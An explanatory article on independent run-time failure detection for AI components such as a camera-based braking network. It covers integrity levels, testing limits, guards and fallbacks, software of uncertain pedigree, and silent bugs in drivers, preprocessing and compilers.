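# Independent failure detection for AI components that run inside software of uneven integrity

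## What do integrity and independent detection mean?

Independent failure detection is a safety engineering technique for functions that engineers cannot show will always work. They build a separate mechanism that checks the function while it runs and signals when it has gone wrong. Railway interlocks and reactor shutdown systems are earlier, related examples. The technique matters for artificial intelligence because trained models, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules, are now used where a wrong output can injure someone. An *AI component* is a trained model together with the function it performs in a larger system. It depends on drivers, libraries, an operating system and application code, together called its *host software*. Much of this is software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP), meaning that its development process is unknown or did not follow a safety standard.

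The example here is an illustrative camera-based braking function, much simpler than a real product. A camera behind the windscreen sends pictures to a vehicle computer. A driver program copies each frame into memory, a library resizes it, a neural network marks the pedestrians and vehicles in it, and application code calculates how soon the car will reach them. If that is too soon, the application code sends a brake command. The AI component is the network and its task of spotting obstacles, and the rest of the software is host software.

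### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech treats the words as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the distinctions in detail. A *fault* is a defect, such as a bug that makes the camera driver keep handing over the same old frame when the computer is very busy. The fault is dormant until the load rises. Then the memory holds a picture of the road as it was a second ago, and that wrong internal state is an *error*. Many errors have no further effect. On an empty road the old frame looks much like the new one, and the load drops without anyone noticing the error. But if a child has stepped off the kerb in that second, the car does not brake, and that departure from required behaviour is a *failure*.

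This is a *silent failure* because nothing crashed and no warning light came on. The chain repeats at each level of a system, since the driver program's failure is a fault for the braking function.

A function can also meet its written specification and still fail because the specification was inadequate. Some of the worst accidents happen when components each meet their requirements but interact badly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among these accidents. They still concentrate on component failures, because current machine learning is unreliable enough to be a large source of them.

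The same two authors describe a system as being in one of four states: working, in error, safely failed or unsafely failed. *Fault avoidance* means keeping the system in the working state through very rigorous engineering. *Fault tolerance* means expecting errors and returning the system to working order before they turn into failures. *Failure management and resilience* means steering the system into a safe failure where possible, and recovering afterwards whether or not the failure was safe. A faulty train that stops and goes to the depot has failed safely. A crash is an unsafe failure, and recovering from it might mean redesigning the signals. Avižienis and colleagues divide the subject into four means instead, with fault removal and fault forecasting as separate categories, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

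Safety engineering has traditionally relied on avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby think, for quantitative reasons, that avoidance cannot be the main strategy for AI components.

### Integrity levels and their failure rates

An *integrity level* is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously engineers must build a function, based on the risk it carries. (Avižienis and colleagues use "integrity" to mean the absence of improper alterations to a system.) IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers estimate the risk of a hazard with no protection in place, then assign a safety function to reduce that risk to what they can tolerate. Each further factor of ten in the required reduction raises the SIL by roughly one.

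| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Probability of failure on demand, or *pfd*, suits a function that acts only when something else goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example. A failure rate per hour suits a function that is always in control. Both measures apply to the braking function, because missing a pedestrian is a failure on demand, while braking hard for a shadow can happen in any hour of driving.

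Cars have their own scale under ISO 26262, from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Engineers derive the level from the severity of the possible injury, the time a car spends exposed to the hazard, and the chance that a typical driver could prevent the injury. Loss of braking on all wheels is rated ASIL D. These grades are qualitative, and ISO 26262 has no official conversion to SILs, although trade publications often place ASIL D next to SIL 3. Aircraft have design assurance levels (DALs), with A the strictest.

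The best-known figure in the field is aviation's 10⁻⁹, or one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition gets a limit of one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

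Self-driving cars may need a safety target in the same range as that of airliners. The United States has a little over 10 road deaths per billion miles. A self-driving car with one death per billion miles, at an average of 30 miles an hour, would cause about 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept that rate, and consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible.

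An integrity level is a target plus a set of working practices, not a measurement. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what building to a given safety integrity level (SIL) proves about the dependability achieved.

### Why testing runs out

Why not just drive the car until the number is proven? Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper derives the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failure:

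t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half. A system that has survived 1,000 hours has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving a billion. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take around 115,000 years on one system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take over a century.

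The formula assumes a constant failure rate and one particular way of representing ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini admit that these details are open to dispute, but changing them would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by asking how long a tester would wait to see the first failure. Their target was ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure per ten-hour flight, so one system would need about 1.14 million years of testing, and 10,000 systems tested in parallel would need 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that part 7 of IEC 61508 acknowledges the difficulty, even though part 3 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4.

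Faster computers are only a limited help. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that emulators make very long tests feasible, but testers then have to trust the test equipment and the "oracle" that judges whether each output was right. For the braking function, the simulator would have to reproduce rain, glare and running children accurately.

Car makers have far more vehicles in use than aircraft makers. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate a billion hours in under three years. But those hours are ordinary journeys by the public, so makers would learn of a fatal fault when it killed someone. The software will probably also change during that time, and a repair can introduce a new fault.

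Testing can in principle support a modest target, such as a failure probability of 10⁻³, but only if testers draw their cases at random from realistic operating conditions, which is hard to do.

### What understanding the design adds

Regulators certify airliners without testing them for 115,000 years because they can also rely on knowledge of the design. The formula above applies to an observer who knows only the test result, but the engineers of a flight control system know much more. They have listed the hazards and derived requirements from them. They can then argue, in Bloomfield and Rushby's outline, that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything else in the program, such as unused parts of a library, does no harm. The organised collection of claims, evidence and argument is called an *assurance case*.

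Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, with well-founded confidence of this kind, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours, instead of n. A new aircraft type might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying. That requires 10,000 hours of testing without failure, and the first year's failure-free flying then supports the claim for the second year.

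Littlewood and Strigini were less optimistic about how much design knowledge can establish. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds in the next one is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten straight successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that it fails. They concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to validate the very highest levels of dependability for complex software. The safety record of airliners supports the more optimistic view, but that record comes from after the aircraft entered service, and there is little hard evidence about which practices produced it. The dispute hardly matters for AI components, because both views require strong prior grounds for confidence, which a trained model does not offer.

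A reviewer can check the image-resizing code against its specification, but no one has written down what a pedestrian looks like to the network. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training data as the specification, and an incomplete one, because no one can collect every possible input. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights, and an engineer could inspect every one and still not know why the network identifies a certain shape as a person. The reason might be a bad one, as with a system the report mentions that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

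Mathematical proofs can show that a network will withstand certain narrow kinds of disturbance, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore relies on testing, which again requires a billion hours. The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards.

### The guarded arrangement

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI component as little as possible and putting something simpler around it. A *detector* is a mechanism that establishes, during operation, that the AI component or its host software has failed. In the braking example, it could be a small program on a separate chip that checks whether the frame number keeps advancing. A *guard* is a detector that can block or override an output. The *fallback* is the simpler function that takes over when the guard intervenes, such as a radar-based brake that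 cannot tell a pedestrian from a post but stops for anything solid and close. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system does no harm.

When the camera driver gets stuck, the frame number stops advancing. The detector flags this after a few missed frames, the guard disconnects the network from the brakes, and the radar takes over. If the radar has also failed, the system goes to its safe state. For a train that means standing still, but the safe state for a car is less obvious because stopping in the fast lane is itself a hazard. With an attentive driver at the wheel, it might be to switch off the automatic brake and show a warning on the dashboard.

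This design lets engineers concentrate their most rigorous work on the guard, which is small enough to understand, and the whole system can still be safe even if the network is mediocre. This works only if faults in the host software cannot reach the guard. Engineers therefore use *partitioning*, which isolates pieces of software so that one cannot corrupt another, delay it or starve it of resources. They also look for any *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause disables both the function and its detector.

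It also works only if the guard has something reliable to check against. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check that, and conventional guidance can bring the aircraft back, so the guard needs no machine learning. The braking function is harder to guard. Counting frames is easy, but to notice a pedestrian the function has overlooked, the guard has to perceive the road. If it does so with another trained model, that model needs assurance too.

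### Detecting a failure and preventing harm

A detector can be useful even if it cannot intervene. If a self-driving car should keep one metre away from pedestrians, a program can count how often it comes closer. Frequent violations may indicate a dirty sensor if they occur in one car, or a design flaw if they occur across the fleet. Engineers can learn about such faults from the counts before anyone is hurt, but counting does not protect a pedestrian who is already in front of the car.

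Protection needs a correct detection, enough time to act, and a remedy that works. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers almost 14 metres every second, and hard braking (8 metres per second squared) stops it in about 12 metres. If a guard takes half a second to confirm the failure before braking, the car travels about 7 metres more and hits a pedestrian who was 15 metres away, even though the detection was correct. A system can therefore have excellent *coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that its detector catches, and still prevent few injuries.

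The remedy may also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes worked moderately well against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions.

A guard can also cause harm. A *false alarm* is an intervention when nothing dangerous has happened, and if the guard is a brake, a false alarm can cause the car behind to run into the back. The possibility of false alarms can also restrict the main driving system, even if none occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this system must take a "hair-trigger" emergency brake into account, and may have to give up a manoeuvre that it has correctly calculated to be safe because the manoeuvre would set off the brake.

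## Why does AI run inside software not built for safety?

Most of the software that hosts a braking function's neural network was written for other purposes. The function's maker may train the network itself, but it usually gets the framework, compiler, driver and operating system from elsewhere, and often much of the application code too. Each layer has its own supplier and release schedule, and some come with far more safety evidence than others.

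### The layers of the stack

The *model file* contains the network's weights and a description of the calculations that use them. The carmaker or a specialist supplier produces a new file each time it retrains the network. Retraining can change every weight, so a reviewer cannot check the changes line by line, as they could with ordinary code. The evidence for a new version is mostly fresh test results.

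Engineers train the network in a *framework*, a library of ready-made operations for building and running neural networks. The best known are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's TensorFlow. Both have large test suites and many users who report bugs, but their developers did not build them to a safety standard. Most of those users are researchers and internet companies, whose programs can crash without injuring anyone.

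A vehicle often does not run the framework itself. A *compiler* or conversion tool, usually from the chip maker, turns the model file into code for the vehicle's chip. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, followed a small network through this process at the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. The network estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a position sensor. The tool imports the model, converts its numbers to a less precise format that the chip handles quickly (*quantisation*), simplifies the calculation, and generates code. Any of these steps can alter the output, so the team set a limit on the total:

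E(import) + E(quantisation) + E(optimisation) + E(code) ≤ 1 degree

The network outputs the sine and cosine of the angle, and one degree corresponds to an error of about 0.017 in those values. After conversion, more than 95 per cent of the errors were within 0.005. This is good evidence that the conversion is usually harmless, but it does not limit the worst error, and the team assumed that code generation worked correctly. A pedestrian detector is harder to check in this way because a small numerical difference can change a borderline pedestrian from "detected" to "not detected", and there is no equivalent of one degree against which to judge that difference.

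The converted network may run on an *accelerator*, a processor that does many multiplications at once, such as a graphics chip. The operating system controls it through a driver. The chip maker normally writes this driver and revises it for new chips and framework versions, because nobody else knows the hardware well enough. Customers often receive the driver without the full source code. Some chip makers sell automotive versions with safety documentation, but these versions tie the customer to particular chips and software versions.

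AI developers usually work on Linux, so frameworks and drivers tend to support it early. Thousands of programmers contribute to its *kernel*, the core that manages memory and processor time, and they released six new versions in 2025. They don't develop it to a safety standard. A carmaker can instead buy a small commercial operating system such as QNX, which is available with ASIL D certification, but the carmaker then needs drivers and AI software that run on it.

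The *application code* joins the other layers together. In a self-driving car it also has to locate the vehicle, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Many groups start from one of two open-source packages, Autoware or Baidu's Apollo. Tabani and colleagues report in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* that developers wrote much of today's driving software for the mainstream market, with no critical use in mind. This makes it uncertain how closely the software follows the safety guidelines, so the team measured Apollo against them.

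### Why engineers use it anyway

One reason is the amount of code. A modern car has more than six times as many lines of code as the Android operating system and twenty times as many as a Boeing 787, according to TU Eindhoven's *Improving the safety of next-generation software for self and connected driving* (2023). Writing all of it to ASIL D would be far too expensive. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome noted in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* that mass-market software lowers development costs and may be the only practical way to build some systems in time.

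Hardware further limits the choice of software. The braking network needs an accelerator to process camera frames as fast as they arrive. The accelerator needs its maker's driver, which supports only certain operating systems and framework versions, so choosing a chip also determines much of the software stack.

Access to research code is another reason AI runs inside software not built for safety. Researchers usually publish a new kind of network together with the code that runs it, so a company that uses the same framework can try it within days. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025) explain in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* that building a complete driving system from scratch means doing research in perception, planning and control, then finding the simulators and sensors to validate the system. Sangeeth Kochanthara's doctoral research at TU Eindhoven found that automotive development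 was moving to open source on an unprecedented scale, and from proprietary languages such as MATLAB towards open ones such as Python.

Safety standards also allow ordinary software. Under ISO 26262, engineers can grade an element QM, for "quality management", if their risk analysis finds that it needs no ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that such an element requires no safety management. This is sensible for a music player, but *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that developers often leave QM-rated AI components out of rigorous safety evaluation as well, and calls the practice "increasingly untenable". A perception network can cause a hazard through slightly inaccurate predictions or biased training data without malfunctioning, and an analysis limited to malfunctions will miss it.

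Even a strict customer may accept some missing evidence. Guidance for the UK Ministry of Defence uses the term *assurance deficit* for any uncertainty or lack of information that weakens a safety claim. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes such deficits as almost inevitable. A project can justify a deficit if the cost of closing it is out of proportion to the benefit. The developers must still identify and defend each deficit, so a team that never examined its driver cannot use this justification.

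### What an assessment of Apollo found

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) is a rare systematic study of one of these packages. It covers Apollo 7.0's perception system, which works out where the car is and what surrounds it, on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway.

The assessors described the operating conditions on that stretch, listed the hazards and graded their risks, which gave them safety goals for the whole system. To turn these into goals for each component, they used *fault tree analysis*, which works backwards from a harmful event to the component failures that could cause it. They wrote detailed requirements from the component goals, with separate lists for conventional software and for machine learning. Finally, they searched Apollo's design for a measure that would meet each requirement.

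They wrote 58 requirements and judged that the design met 38. The design met every requirement for conventional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning.

One explanation is that engineers have had decades to work out sound conventional designs, which Apollo's developers could copy. Learned perception has no comparable stock of proven designs. The result does not show that the conventional code is correct, because a design can include a check for stale camera frames while the code for that check has a bug. The assessment also covers only one version of Apollo on one short road.

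### Software of uncertain pedigree

Safety engineers were using software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP) long before neural networks became common. In 2001, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a study of the problem that it had commissioned from the consultancy Adelard. In that study, Bishop and colleagues counted graphics libraries, compilers, operating system kernels, database engines and complete industrial controllers as SOUP. The two main difficulties they saw were that SOUP is usually a "black box" with little design documentation, and that it often has functions the safety application doesn't need but that could interfere with it.

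They recommended that engineers analyse how each piece of SOUP could fail dangerously, then choose from a list of defences. The right-hand column gives examples of these defences for the braking function.

| Defence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Isolates the SOUP, physically or functionally | The camera software cannot write to the brake controller's memory |
| Wrapper | Restricts which SOUP features the application can use | The application can call only the resizing function of the image library |
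| Diversity | Does the same job with different SOUP | Two networks run in different frameworks, and a program compares them |
| Safety and credibility checks | Test the SOUP's results inside the wrapper | The wrapper rejects a pedestrian who moves 20 metres between frames |
| External checks and interlocks | Limit the consequences from outside | A radar-based brake acts if the car gets too close to an obstacle |
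| Dynamic checks | Reveal software that has locked up | A timer raises an alarm if no new frame arrives |

Engineers can do without run-time defences altogether if they can show that the SOUP fails rarely enough. Heavy use can help to show this, because users find faults and developers remove them. Bishop and colleagues gave a formula for the effect:

MTTF ≥ e·t / (N·d)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, t is the total time that all users have run the software, N is the number of faults at release, d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before someone fixes it, and e is the constant 2.718.

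To derive the formula, suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ and the developers remove it after the first one. The probability that it remains after time t is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ·e^(−λt). A fault with a high λ contributes little because the developers have almost certainly removed it already, and one with a low λ contributes little because it rarely causes a failure. The contribution is greatest at λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). N faults together contribute at most N/(e·t), and inverting this gives the formula for d = 1. If each failure has only a one in d chance of leading to a repair, the worst-case failure rate is d times higher. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, stressed that this is a worst-case bound and not a best estimate.

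Suppose a library had 100 faults at release, the developers fix each fault after it causes one failure, and 10,000 copies have run continuously for a year. The mean time to failure is at least 2.718 × 10,000 / 100, or about 272 years. That is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range even if every failure is dangerous.

Now the developers release an upgrade that adds 20 new faults, and users have run it for a total of only 10 years. The new faults alone cap the bound at 2.718 × 10 / 20, or about 1.4 years. That corresponds to about 8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The library may be nearly as reliable as before, but the engineer no longer has the evidence to show it.

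The 10,000 copies would take about ten weeks to accumulate 2,000 years of use, which would bring the figure for the new faults back to 272 years. By then the next kernel or framework version may be out. Bishop and colleagues warned that the reliability of software that keeps changing may not grow overall, and can even decline in the long run. They advised organisations to standardise on a few SOUP products, obtain their fault histories, and try new versions in low-integrity applications first. A carmaker can also stay on an old version and accept only bug fixes, but it then gives up the new functions and hardware support that made the software attractive.

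For AI, the doubtful assumption is that developers fix each fault after one failure. Users report crashes, but they rarely report silent failures because they don't notice them. If only one failure in a thousand leads to a repair, the 272 years shrink to about 100 days. The hours also have to be relevant, and a library that was used to sort holiday photographs may not have run the functions that a car needs. The formula is of little help for the network itself because it assumes a countable set of faults that developers remove one at a time, whereas retraining can correct one mistake and introduce others.

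### The DUST-EXPERT case

Bishop and colleagues illustrated their method with DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on protection against dust explosions. It is an *expert system*, which applies rules written by specialists. Its target was SIL 2, a rate of between one dangerous result per 1,000 consultations and one per 100. The rules ran in Prolog, a logic programming language, the user interface was in Microsoft C++, and everything ran on Microsoft Windows.

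Adelard, which also developed DUST-EXPERT, started from a mathematical specification of what the program should do. *The DUST-EXPERT Story* (Clement, Cottam and colleagues) describes how the developers derived an oracle from this specification to judge the program's answers in statistical tests, which were meant to show that the program met a failure target of 10⁻³. For 99 per cent confidence in that figure, a tester needs about 4,600 randomly chosen cases without a failure, which is feasible for a desktop program that answers questions.

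The developers then listed what could go wrong in each piece of SOUP. If the Prolog system produced faulty code, a separate analysis of the program or the statistical tests should reveal it. If the interface corrupted a number, the user could notice because the program displayed the inputs again. To detect unstable calculations, the developers used *interval arithmetic*, which computes a range instead of a single value. A very wide range indicates an unreliable result. They relied on the user to notice if Windows crashed or froze.

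That last defence works because nothing dangerous happens while the user restarts the computer. The braking function cannot wait for a restart, and a driver cannot see that a camera frame is a second old. A pedestrian detector also has no mathematical specification from which to derive an oracle. DUST-EXPERT therefore supports only the conclusion that careful engineers can use SOUP at a modest integrity level when they can specify the right answer and the failures are either visible or harmless. Both accounts of the case come from Adelard, although the Health and Safety Executive ran its own tests.

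### Hardening or guarding

DUST-EXPERT combined rigorous development with run-time checks. Engineers disagree about which of the two to rely on more for AI components. Some want to *harden* the system by raising the integrity of the host software and the model until both can be trusted. Others would rather place little trust in either and guard them with run-time checks.

Different layers are hardened in different ways. For host software, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues analysed a commercial product's source code, without running it, to support the product's use in a safety-related system (*Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP*). The Linux Foundation's ELISA project works on methods and tools for companies that want to certify systems containing Linux, though it does not certify Linux itself. A *certifiable inference runtime* would replace the framework in the vehicle with a much smaller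 program that can only run a trained network. Its developers can leave out the training functions and fix memory use in advance, which makes the program small enough to build to a safety standard.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapted every software requirement in part 6 of ISO 26262 to machine learning and added new ones to fill gaps. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy". Scholz and colleagues tested their rotor network by disturbing its inputs. With electrical noise, brief dropouts or wrongly scaled signals, more than 95 per cent of its estimates stayed within 3 degrees of the true angle. A constant offset in the sensor readings could reduce accuracy more. They suggest retraining the network with such offsets and using run-time monitoring to detect the errors that remain.

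The best argument for hardening is that a guard cannot make up for a component that fails too often. Suppose that the braking function fails dangerously once in 100 hours and the guard catches 99.9 per cent of these failures. One failure still gets through every 100,000 hours, which is only just good enough for SIL 1. The guard would also intervene about once every 100 hours, and drivers would soon want to switch it off. If hardening made the failures 100 times rarer, both missed failures and interventions would be 100 times rarer too. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guarding, concede that both approaches are necessary, because guards often need AI to perceive their surroundings.

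Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guarding starts from the kind of evidence available. Hardening requires evidence that a network and everything beneath it will fail very rarely. Testing alone cannot provide this, and engineers do not understand the network well enough to fill the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attempts to make AI itself trustworthy often fail to assess realistically the possible harms or the level of confidence needed to rule them out. A guarded design needs much less evidence about the AI component and copes better with change. A new framework version undermines the evidence for a hardened stack, but a small guard on its own processor stays the same, and most of the evidence for it remains valid. They describe their methods as very similar to those that engineers developed for SOUP, but Bloomfield worked on both, so the resemblance is not independent support.

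The Apollo result supports guarding for perception. Apollo's design already met all the conventional requirements, so more work on those would not have removed any of the 20 shortfalls. A network can fail to detect a child even when the operating system running it has no faults. Hardening looks more promising for something like the rotor network, which has a handful of inputs, a correct answer that engineers can measure, and a tolerance in degrees.

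Guarding also depends on some hardening. Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers in which a guard that uses AI has a simpler guard, and so on down to one that engineers have built and verified by conventional means. The boundaries between these layers depend on operating systems and communication links, which Bloomfield and Rushby count among the hardest engineering problems in computer science. They want only well-proven products there, not "homespun" solutions. A carmaker that leaves its camera software on ordinary Linux still needs a high-integrity platform for the last guard.

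## What goes wrong in the software around the model?

A braking function can miss a pedestrian because the network fails to detect the person in a good image, the camera driver delivered an old image, the compiler introduced an error into the calculation, or the application code mishandled a correct result. These failures look the same from outside because the brakes get no command in any of them. But they need different repairs, since retraining the network does not fix a faulty camera driver.

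### Telling model errors from host-software errors

Engineers can often tell which kind of error they have by replaying the failure. They take the raw data the car recorded, prepare it exactly as in training, and run the same weights on a slow but trusted implementation. The error is in the model if the pedestrian is still missing, and in the host software or the chip if the pedestrian appears. This requires recordings of both the raw data and the car's own output, which investigators don't always have.

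*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives an example of model error. It tested a ready-trained pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, using 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. For any pedestrian within 30 metres, the network had to report a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. It broke this rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, with no internal sign of trouble. Yang and Wang chose these scenarios to be hard, so 31 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. In one of the failures, the network missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row because of glare from low sun. The software around the network worked normally, so a replay would give the same result. The National Academies trace such model errors to gaps in the training data, rare situations and mistakes by the people who label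 the images.

Host-software errors have a longer research record, most of it based on bug reports. An early study of TensorFlow covered 175 reports, according to *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025). *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) describes two later studies, one in which Chen and colleagues classified 800 defects from four frameworks and another in which Tambon and colleagues studied silent defects. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) identifies 34 symptoms and 28 root causes of bugs in frameworks that spread a model over many processors. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020) examined 499 bugs in the driving software Apollo and Autoware and found that wrongly implemented algorithms and wrong configurations were the most common causes.

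These studies count bugs, not failures per hour, so a bug that causes a failure every minute counts the same as one that causes a failure once a year. The published shares probably also understate silent failures, which users rarely report.

### Crashes and hangs

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates *crash bugs*, such as exceptions, endless hangs and memory errors, from *silent bugs*, such as wrong outputs and lost performance. Crash bugs are much easier to detect, but in a car they are detected only if another program monitors for them.

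Suppose a library fails to release a little memory after every frame. After nine hours of driving, the memory runs out, and the operating system stops the network's program and writes a line in a log. The application code reads the network's latest result from shared memory, where the last result was an empty list of obstacles. It keeps reading that empty list 30 times a second, so the car doesn't brake for anyone. The braking function has failed silently, even though the log shows the crash.

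Short tests will not expose a leak like this. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* mentions research on framework defects that crash an application only after a long run. A hang can be harder to spot than a crash because the operating system still lists the program as running, even though two parts of it may each be waiting for the other to finish. Neither the leak nor the hang is a model error, and the model would detect the pedestrian in a replay.

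### Late and stale data

A frame can also arrive intact but too late. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. Suppose the chip slows down in hot weather and needs 40 milliseconds. If the driver program queues waiting frames and never drops any, the delay grows by one second for every six seconds of driving. After half a minute, the network is processing a picture five seconds old. Even a queue limited to ten frames adds 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 5 metres.

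The frame numbers keep advancing, so a simple frame counter would raise no alarm. Each of the network's answers is correct for its own frame, so the model is not at fault. The only error is that the answers are out of date, and software cannot detect this unless it records when each picture was taken.

Delays also cause errors when the application code combines data from different sensors. If the camera result is 200 milliseconds older than the radar result, a car at the same speed has moved almost 3 metres between them. The code may then fail to match the two readings and treat one pedestrian as two low-confidence objects.

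Makkouk and colleagues studied performance defects in deep learning frameworks. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* links these defects to real-time tasks such as autonomous driving. A framework update that makes one operation 20 per cent slower may only raise a web company's electricity bill, but it can push a braking function past its deadline.

### Inputs prepared in the wrong way

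A network works properly only if its input is prepared the same way as in training. A colour image stores red, green and blue values for each pixel. The widely used image library OpenCV puts blue first, while much training code puts red first. If a developer changes the image-loading code and forgets to swap the order, the network receives a picture in which a red coat is blue. The picture has the right size and number format, so no check fails. The network still recognises most people by their shape, and a short test drive looks normal. It mainly misses people in borderline cases, such as a distant pedestrian at dusk. A different resizing method or brightness scale can have the same effect.

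Engineers can easily mistake this for a model error, because the network did compute the wrong answer. If they then replay the case using the car's own preparation code, they reproduce the fault, conclude that the model is weak, and retrain it needlessly.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, had a related fault. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how, from 5 August 2025, the company sent some short requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs. At first the error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages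 tended to go to the same server.

The routing error was clearly in the host software. Anthropic does not explain why the long-input configuration gave worse answers to short requests, so it is unclear from its account whether the model itself behaved differently under that configuration or the software on those servers damaged the answers.

### Compiler and numerical errors

A compiled model should give the same answers as the original, apart from small rounding differences. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cases where models compiled with torch.compile, the compiler that comes with PyTorch, did not. They started with 2,542 reports from two years and discarded requests for help, crashes, duplicates and anything that PyTorch's developers had not confirmed and explained. That left 116 bugs that produced wrong outputs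 without a crash or a warning. The original and compiled versions have the same weights, so model error does not explain the differences between their outputs.

One of these bugs made a compiled model repeat an old answer. The model, a small test case, kept a counter that rose by one at each run and used it to pick the next number from a list. Six runs should have given 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled model gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so a test that stopped after four runs would have missed the bug. To save time, the compiler had stored an earlier version of the calculation, and it reused that version without checking that the counter had changed.

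The most common type, 25 of the 116 bugs, involved operations that change data in place instead of copying it. A program can refer to the same memory by two names, and the compiler sometimes failed to account for this, so a change made under one name did not appear under the other. Another 23 bugs arose when the compiler generated code for the processor, over half of them because the new code rounded differently or used a less stable formula. Those bugs appeared with extreme or unusual inputs, which a test on typical pictures may not include.

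Wrong outputs are a common kind of compiler bug. PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports as high priority in the year to April 2025, of which 138 concerned torch.compile. Of those 138, 57 were about wrong outputs, almost as many as about crashes. Li and colleagues also tried five existing tools that search for compiler bugs automatically. Together, the tools found only 33.8 per cent of the bugs in the team's benchmark, and none of those that arose when the compiler first worked out the model's structure. Most such tools compile and run each model once, so they cannot expose the counter bug. The team's own tool found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

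These proportions may not carry over to cars, because a vehicle's compiler usually converts a fixed model in advance, whereas torch.compile works while the program runs. An earlier study of compilers for fixed models, which Li and colleagues cite, found that a smaller but still worrying share of bugs led to wrong outputs (151 of 575, or 26.3 per cent).

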